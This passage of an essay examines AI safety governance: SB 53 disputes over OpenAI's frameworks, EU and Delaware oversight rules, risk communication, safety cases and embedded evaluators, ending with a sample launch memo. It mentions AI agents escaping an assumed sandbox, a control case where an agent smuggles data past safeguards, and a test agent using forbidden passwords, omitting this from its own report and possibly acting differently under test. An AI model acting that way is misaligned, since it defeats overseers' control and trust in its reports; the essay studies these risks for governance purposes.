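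SB 53 may soon be changed or overridden. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, a House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ziosi, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), treats SB 53 as a first step and wants California to ensure that companies report enough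 about serious incidents.

### When engineers' prose became a legal commitment

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety rules and makes it illegal to break them. The first public dispute about this began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cyberattack ability, one level below Critical. OpenAI gave the rating without "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, and called this "a precautionary approach", Fortune (2026) reported.

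The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law within days. Its argument, as reported by Fortune (2026), went like this:

1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber ability, to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.
2. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High.
3. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.
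4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework.

OpenAI rejected the first step. It said a model needs these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods (Fortune). On that reading, a model rated High for hacking alone needs protection only against people who misuse it. GPT-5.3-Codex had some of that protection. OpenAI had trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model.

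OpenAI's reading makes some engineering sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that needed it, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that this was the rule. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, so it matters whether OpenAI changed the rule or only explained it. Engineers don't expect that question about their prose, because an engineer confused by the sentence would have asked whoever wrote it.

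The law gives companies a good-faith defence for misleading statements, but not for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading could still be a violation, although the fine depends on the violation's severity. No court has ruled on which reading is right.

OpenAI's caution created the legal problem. If it had waited for firm evidence before rating the model High, the Midas Project would have had no case. A careful lawyer might now advise a company to hold back its precautionary ratings, or to write "may consider" in its framework where engineers had written "requires". Either change would reduce the company's legal exposure to the Attorney General, but it would also leave executives with less information.

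In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. OpenAI promises in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it complied, and that its *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment of loss of control.

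This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because readers can see that the tiers are missing without having to interpret a phrase. If OpenAI did assign tiers, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results, and if it didn't assign them, it broke its own promise. This may have happened because the company wrote one framework for regulators and kept testing its models under another, so the engineers' process didn't produce what the company had promised in the legal document.

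### What the frameworks committed companies to

Stelling and colleagues found in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, that most frameworks contained few enforceable commitments. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

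Governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median company scored 20%, but a company that matched the best of its competitors on every point would have scored 75%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which lets boards in other industries check what managers tell them.

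These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a good risk officer and a vague document would score badly. The benchmark also came from an earlier proposal led by one of the same researchers. A young industry can be expected to fall short of nuclear power, as this one does, but its youth is a weak excuse for the governance scores because companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

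Since then, SB 53 has begun requiring large developers to describe their internal governance, OpenAI has published a second framework, and Anthropic has revised its policy several times. But KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain red lines.

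### Europe says who should be responsible

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than SB 53 about who is responsible for risk. It applies to the most capable models, whose dangers the AI Act calls systemic risks. A signatory has to divide responsibility for these risks across the company, and is presumed to have done this properly if it fills four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees the work. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the activities that create the risk. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works.

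The third role matters most for passing on warnings, because it gives an engineer a senior person to go to who loses nothing when a launch is delayed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also its chief science officer, would be poorly suited to it.

The code also covers risk culture, which few laws do. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it, and evidence that people use the internal channels and that managers act on what they hear. Good survey results are harder to get than a reporting hotline, though a company could design a survey to produce them.

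Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on the market, though they sometimes get a few more weeks. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is hurt, so these rules come closer than California's to covering an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

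Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show that they comply in another way. Under the Act, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note that the AI Office is part of the Commission and not legally independent. The office helps develop codes of practice and monitors the companies that sign them. Its part in developing the codes should help it understand what a vague phrase was supposed to mean, but its lack of independence exposes it to political pressure over when to enforce that phrase.

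### Why ignorance doesn't protect a Delaware board

Delaware's duty of oversight comes from court decisions rather than a statute. Directors breach it if they act in bad faith. To establish bad faith, shareholders can try to show that the board made no real attempt to set up a system for hearing about serious problems, or that it had a system and knowingly ignored the warnings that came through. The judge who set out the duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

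Suing directors for failing to oversee safety became less difficult in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. For years, managers had received test results and inspection reports that showed problems. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes contained no sign that the bad reports had reached it. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. But the company made only ice cream, so its directors had a duty to oversee food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the manuals and inspections did not amount to a system for the board to monitor safety, and it let the case go ahead.

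Boeing's shareholders won a similar ruling in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The court let their lawsuit continue on allegations that the board had no aircraft safety committee, received no regular reports on aircraft safety, and had no system for employees' safety complaints to reach it. The shareholders also argued that the board had treated the first crash as a public-relations problem instead of a warning. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. In both cases the judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so they assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true.

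The McDonald's ruling of 2023 extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment, and the court held that officers must look for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. The claims against McDonald's directors failed because the board had responded once it knew. The ruling could make an AI developer's head of safety or general counsel liable for deliberately failing to report an alarming finding, although shareholders would still have to show bad faith.

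A board with no reporting system can therefore be liable for choosing not to be informed. But the easiest way to avoid liability is to have a system on paper. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. The shareholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The board had assigned the subject to committees, one of which had received a single briefing, and that was enough to defeat a claim of bad faith.

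Shareholders build these cases largely from minutes and board papers. A thick pack of safety papers protects directors whether or not they read it. A frank one can even hurt them, because a director who fails to act on a clear warning is easier to sue than one who received a reassuring summary. The duty therefore creates a strong incentive to report to the board, but a much weaker incentive to report well.

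The SolarWinds judge also doubted that directors could be liable for failing to oversee an ordinary business risk, rather than a breach of the law. SB 53 therefore matters to directors beyond its fines. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework broke a promise, but a large developer that does so now can break California law, which is the kind of failure Delaware judges take most seriously. Anthropic's directors also have far more shareholders who might sue since the company went public.

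### Do companies satisfy these laws with symbols?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law prohibited discrimination but was vague about what compliance required, so employers set up things that looked like compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These spread because other employers had them, and some changed very little about who got hired or promoted. Edelman also argued that judges then learned from the companies what compliance looked like. She and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked.

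The SolarWinds ruling closely fits her argument. So does a concern in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's quarterly risk summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks.

Other research suggests that it depends on the structure. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and bias evaluations did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Workplaces that made a particular person or committee responsible for results did noticeably better, and their training programmes then worked better too. Employers who appoint such people may already care more about diversity, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that explanation. But if the finding also applies to AI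 safety, the EU code's named executives should do more good than the notice SB 53 requires employers to post about employees' rights.

Inspection also seems to matter. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants that had promised US regulators to police themselves under clean-air law, and found that plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely. California requires AI companies to keep many commitments but does not routinely inspect them.

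From January 2027, the state must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents and employee reports it has reviewed. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI developers had a safe year, that nothing met the definitions, or that employees decided reporting wasn't worth the trouble.

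## Which ways of passing on a risk finding have been tested

Laws such as SB 53 can require a company to send warnings to its directors, but the directors still have to understand what they receive. Climate researchers and hospitals have run large studies of how to convey a message accurately. Nobody has published a study of that size from inside an AI company, so developers mostly have to use findings from other fields and judge how much applies to them.

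### Putting a number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether readers understand the words this way. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind. Some saw the sentences as published, along with the IPCC's table of definitions. Others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

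People who saw only the IPCC's probability words, such as "very likely", in sentences matched its intended meaning 27% of the time, and people who also saw the numbers matched it 40% of the time, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma's SciDev.Net news report on the study. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the chance of "very unlikely" events and underestimated the chance of "very likely" ones.

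The researchers randomly assigned participants to each version, so the numbers almost certainly caused the improvement. This is worrying for any company that relies on a glossary of probability words, because the people who did worst had the definitions in front of them. Even with the numbers, 60% of answers were still wrong. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers. An executive who is keen to launch could likewise let that preference influence how they interpret a test result.

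N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, saw no need to change the wording, because policymakers from 195 countries had seen it and none had seriously objected. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that they understood it, because people who misread a word rarely know that they have. Budescu calls this "an illusion of communication".

AI companies could adopt the practice immediately. Anthropic, for example, could put a numerical range beside "very unlikely" in its risk reports. The study measured what members of the public understood, so it did not show how the practice would affect executives' launch decisions. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for catastrophic risks. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would include both the 1 in 200 and the 1 in 100,000 estimates that Feynman collected for the shuttle's engines.

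Experts often avoid numbers because they seem falsely precise, and there is no data on how often AI models cause catastrophes. Giving a wide range answers most of this objection. An executive who reads "very unlikely (our guess is 0.1% to 5%)" learns roughly how big the risk is and how little anyone knows about it.

### Asking the receiver to say it back

Hospital doctors can use a method called I-PASS to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The departing doctor first says how ill the patient is, then summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. Finally, the arriving doctor restates this in their own words.

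Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS with trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then counted errors again over the same months a year after the first count. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

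| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Down 23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | Down 30% |
| Harm that good care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, so the improvement cost almost no time on the ward.

The study compared hospitals before and after they introduced I-PASS, with no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result. To guard against this, the researchers had hospitals start at different times and also measured harm that I-PASS could not have prevented, which should also have fallen if patients had simply been healthier in the second period. But the nurses who searched the records for errors knew whether the hospital had introduced I-PASS yet, although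 the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

The results also varied a lot by hospital and type of error. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them. One hospital cut its error rate from 54.0 to 29.8, and excluding that hospital reduces the overall fall from 23% to about 17%. Medication errors, which made up roughly half of the total, barely changed.

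It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from restating the message, because the trainees also attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role-plays and got feedback from senior doctors who watched them. A later study of orthopaedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found that handovers were still better after 18 months but that readmissions had not changed significantly.

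Restating is probably more useful in an AI company than between doctors, because an engineer and an executive have less training in common and so have more to misunderstand. If the programme manager in the invented launch had said "so it's rare", the engineer could have replied that it would happen about 300 times a day. If the Cruise paralegal who took "Unfortunately no" as the answer to two questions had restated it, he would have learned that his colleague had answered only one.

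Trainee doctors hand over patients every day, though, while a chief executive may approve a major model only a few times a year and so would find the habit harder to form. Senior people may also resent being asked to repeat what they have heard. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that researchers still need to study how well the method lasts among more experienced doctors.

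Restating also helps show whether an executive misunderstood a warning or understood it and overruled it, which outsiders usually can't tell. Hospitals have less need of this. An executive who has written "I understand that this will happen about 300 times a day" can't later blame the engineers for being unclear. Some executives and their lawyers will dislike the practice for that reason.

### Safety cases, and how one became a paper exercise

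A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. In the invented launch, the claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm by using forbidden passwords. The evidence would be the 200 test runs and some tests of the monitoring. The argument would have to show that the tests resemble real use and that the monitors would catch most of the remaining cases. A sceptical reader can then challenge each step separately, which is difficult with a green box.

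No one has tested safety cases the way Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS. The best-known evidence comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Fuel reached a hot pipe, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the crew would have lived if the safety case had been done properly.

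The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of the Nimrod's safety case. According to the inquiry's summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. The Ministry of Defence team then rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years.

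The safety case's long list of unfinished work was a warning of sorts. Saying plainly at the handover meeting that 40% of the hazards had not been fully assessed might have been more useful than the rest of the document.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of "paper safety". He had found military safety cases that were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sat on shelves. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft had one. He also distrusted the diagrams, some yards long, that safety engineers use to link claims to evidence, because a complicated diagram can make a weak argument look rigorous.

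Haddon-Cave's deeper objection was that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. He recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short and having the people who operate the equipment help to write them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly warned in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias and that there was little evidence they work. Haddon-Cave, however, still considers them invaluable when people use them to think.

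Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to AI. Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, wrote one for an imaginary company whose internal AI agent might try to smuggle out data. Testers have the model try to get past the company's safeguards. The argument depends on whether the testers got the most out of the model, whether the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and whether the company extrapolates cautiously from the test results. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on how confident a reader should be in such an argument. They found this hard, but trying helped them improve the argument.

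A more basic difficulty is that nobody can yet specify in advance how a general-purpose model might fail, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A safety case can therefore be sound on every hazard it lists and still miss the most important one.

The closest thing to a real test came in September 2026, when an OpenAI agent reached the internet although the company had assumed in its safety case that it could not. The safety case did not prevent the escape, but OpenAI paused within a week. Writing down in advance what would prove the case wrong takes one sentence and may be the part most worth copying. A developer that writes its own safety case has the inside knowledge Haddon-Cave wanted, but it also has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe, so someone else has to look for flaws in the case.

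### Working on the same document

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a shared document for teams that build AI products. A developer describes a planned system in blocks, one for each stage of the work, such as choosing the data or testing the model. Product managers and designers then go through the blocks with a checklist and write down what might cause harm. In the full version, a language model also plays people the product would affect, such as a teenage customer, and voices their concerns.

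The researchers recruited 18 practitioners and put them in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Every team used three tools on three different projects based on real AI incidents. The product managers and designers found an average of 1.9 problems each with an ordinary Google document and a standard table for listing harms, 3.7 with the blocks and checklist, and 5.6 when they also had the simulated people.

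The problems they found were also more plausible. Two of the researchers rated each problem without knowing which tool had produced it, and the typical likelihood rose from 2 to more than 3 on a four-point scale. Severity didn't change. This would be a good result for an online shop, but a company worried about catastrophes might get a longer list of moderate problems without being any more likely to find the catastrophic one.

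Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the team members were strangers, that each worked alone for about an hour, and that nobody went back to the developer to see whether the plan would change. The study therefore tests whether a document can convey a plan from one profession to another, but not whether anyone acts on the reply. One designer wondered who in her organisation would want a tool for finding problems.

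Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, spent two years working with lawyers on how to diagram the legal risks of medical AI tools. They sent eight lawyers short invented stories and asked for written memos, because lawyers are trained not to answer legal questions without preparation. In one story, a hospital's AI translation tool leaks patients' health information. The researchers and two more lawyers turned the memos into flowcharts of the questions a lawyer would ask, such as whether the hospital required the doctor to use the tool.

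The flowcharts showed that patients would be most likely to sue the doctor, but that the hospital had the most power to prevent the harm, for example by writing error limits into its contract with the developer. Separate memos might not have shown this. Mansi and colleagues did not test whether having the flowchart helps a hospital make better decisions.

An AI developer could still use a lawyer's flowchart before it runs a test. For the office agent, the chart would probably include the questions of whether the password was real and whether the agent hid what it had done, because deceiving the developer can make an event reportable under SB 53. An engineer who has seen those questions knows what to record. But the chart could leave out harms that no law recognises, and its strongest possible result for them would then be "no confirmed violation".

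### Assessors who work inside the company

People with interactional expertise can pass a finding between professions, and some AI companies now let outsiders acquire that expertise on site. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access like an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study the internal workings of models.

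| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Access is probably the most important difference. Someone with an employee's access can find a problem that nobody asked about. An agreed scope can exclude such a problem, as the scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded the sighting in late May. A delay could also matter if it lasts until after a launch. However, "narrow" redactions still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic's research. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that four organisations with different specialties can disagree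 with one another.

Nobody has tested whether embedded assessors help a company's leaders to understand a risk. The best early sign is that METR's staff publicly disputed Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research after working inside the company for eleven weeks. But the main worry about embedded assessors is that they gradually adopt their hosts' point of view, and eleven weeks is a short time for that to happen.

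Banking gives good reason to worry that supervisors will defer to the firms they oversee or fail to follow up on warnings. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him she had seen the deference develop within three weeks. At Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, the lead federal examiner knew in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints. A 2017 review by the examiner's own agency found no record that its examiners had properly followed them up.

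Somebody chose to investigate these failures, so they don't show how often examiners become too lenient. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) found that American banks which received more attention from supervisors took fewer risks and grew no more slowly, which suggests that close supervision can work. But they studied how much attention banks received, not whether examiners were based at the banks.

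AI assessors are in a weaker position than bank examiners because a developer can decline to renew their agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The Hugging Face investigators admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Bank regulators limit how long a lead examiner stays at one large bank, typically to about five years, and AI companies could rotate assessors too. But assessors need time to learn how a company's engineers talk, and rotating them every few months would waste that knowledge.

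### The six runs again, in one memo

A single memo about the 200 runs could have served the engineer, the lawyer and the executive in the invented launch. Nobody has tested the example memo here, but it puts numbers beside words, lists in advance what would prove it wrong and includes a request for the reader to restate it. It contains only facts, which attorney-client privilege wouldn't protect anyway, and the legal advice goes in a separate message. The dissent and its details are newly invented.

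> To: the head of product. Copies: legal, safety team
>
> Please decide by Thursday whether to launch the office agent on Friday or spend three more days testing it.
>
> In 6 of 200 test runs (3%), the agent used a password that we had told it not to use. The true rate in tests like these is probably between 1.4% and 6.4%. We expect 10,000 runs a day after launch, so a 3% rate would mean about 300 forbidden uses a day, with a range of about 140 to 640.
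>
> Our pass mark is 5%. The range extends above it, so we can't say that the agent has passed. Even a 5% rate would mean 500 forbidden uses a day, and we can't find a record of why we chose that mark.
>
> Every test included an exposed password, and all the passwords were fake. Real users may expose fewer, which would lower the daily figure. The agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case the daily figure would be higher.
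>
> We disagree about what to do. Two of the engineers who ran the tests would launch on Friday if we first stop the agent from opening password files. The third would wait, because in run 143 the agent left the password out of its account of what it had done. She wants to know why before customers use it.
>
> Three days would give us another 800 runs. If the agent uses a forbidden password in 30 or fewer of them, the whole range will fall below 5% and we will say that it has passed. If it does so in 58 or more, it has failed. Anywhere in between, we still won't know. A second case like run 143 would make all of us advise against launching, whatever the rate.
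>
> We have asked legal whether we would have to tell anyone if this happened with a customer's real password, and they will answer you separately.
>
> Before you decide, please reply with a sentence or two on what you think we found, so that we can correct anything we have explained badly.
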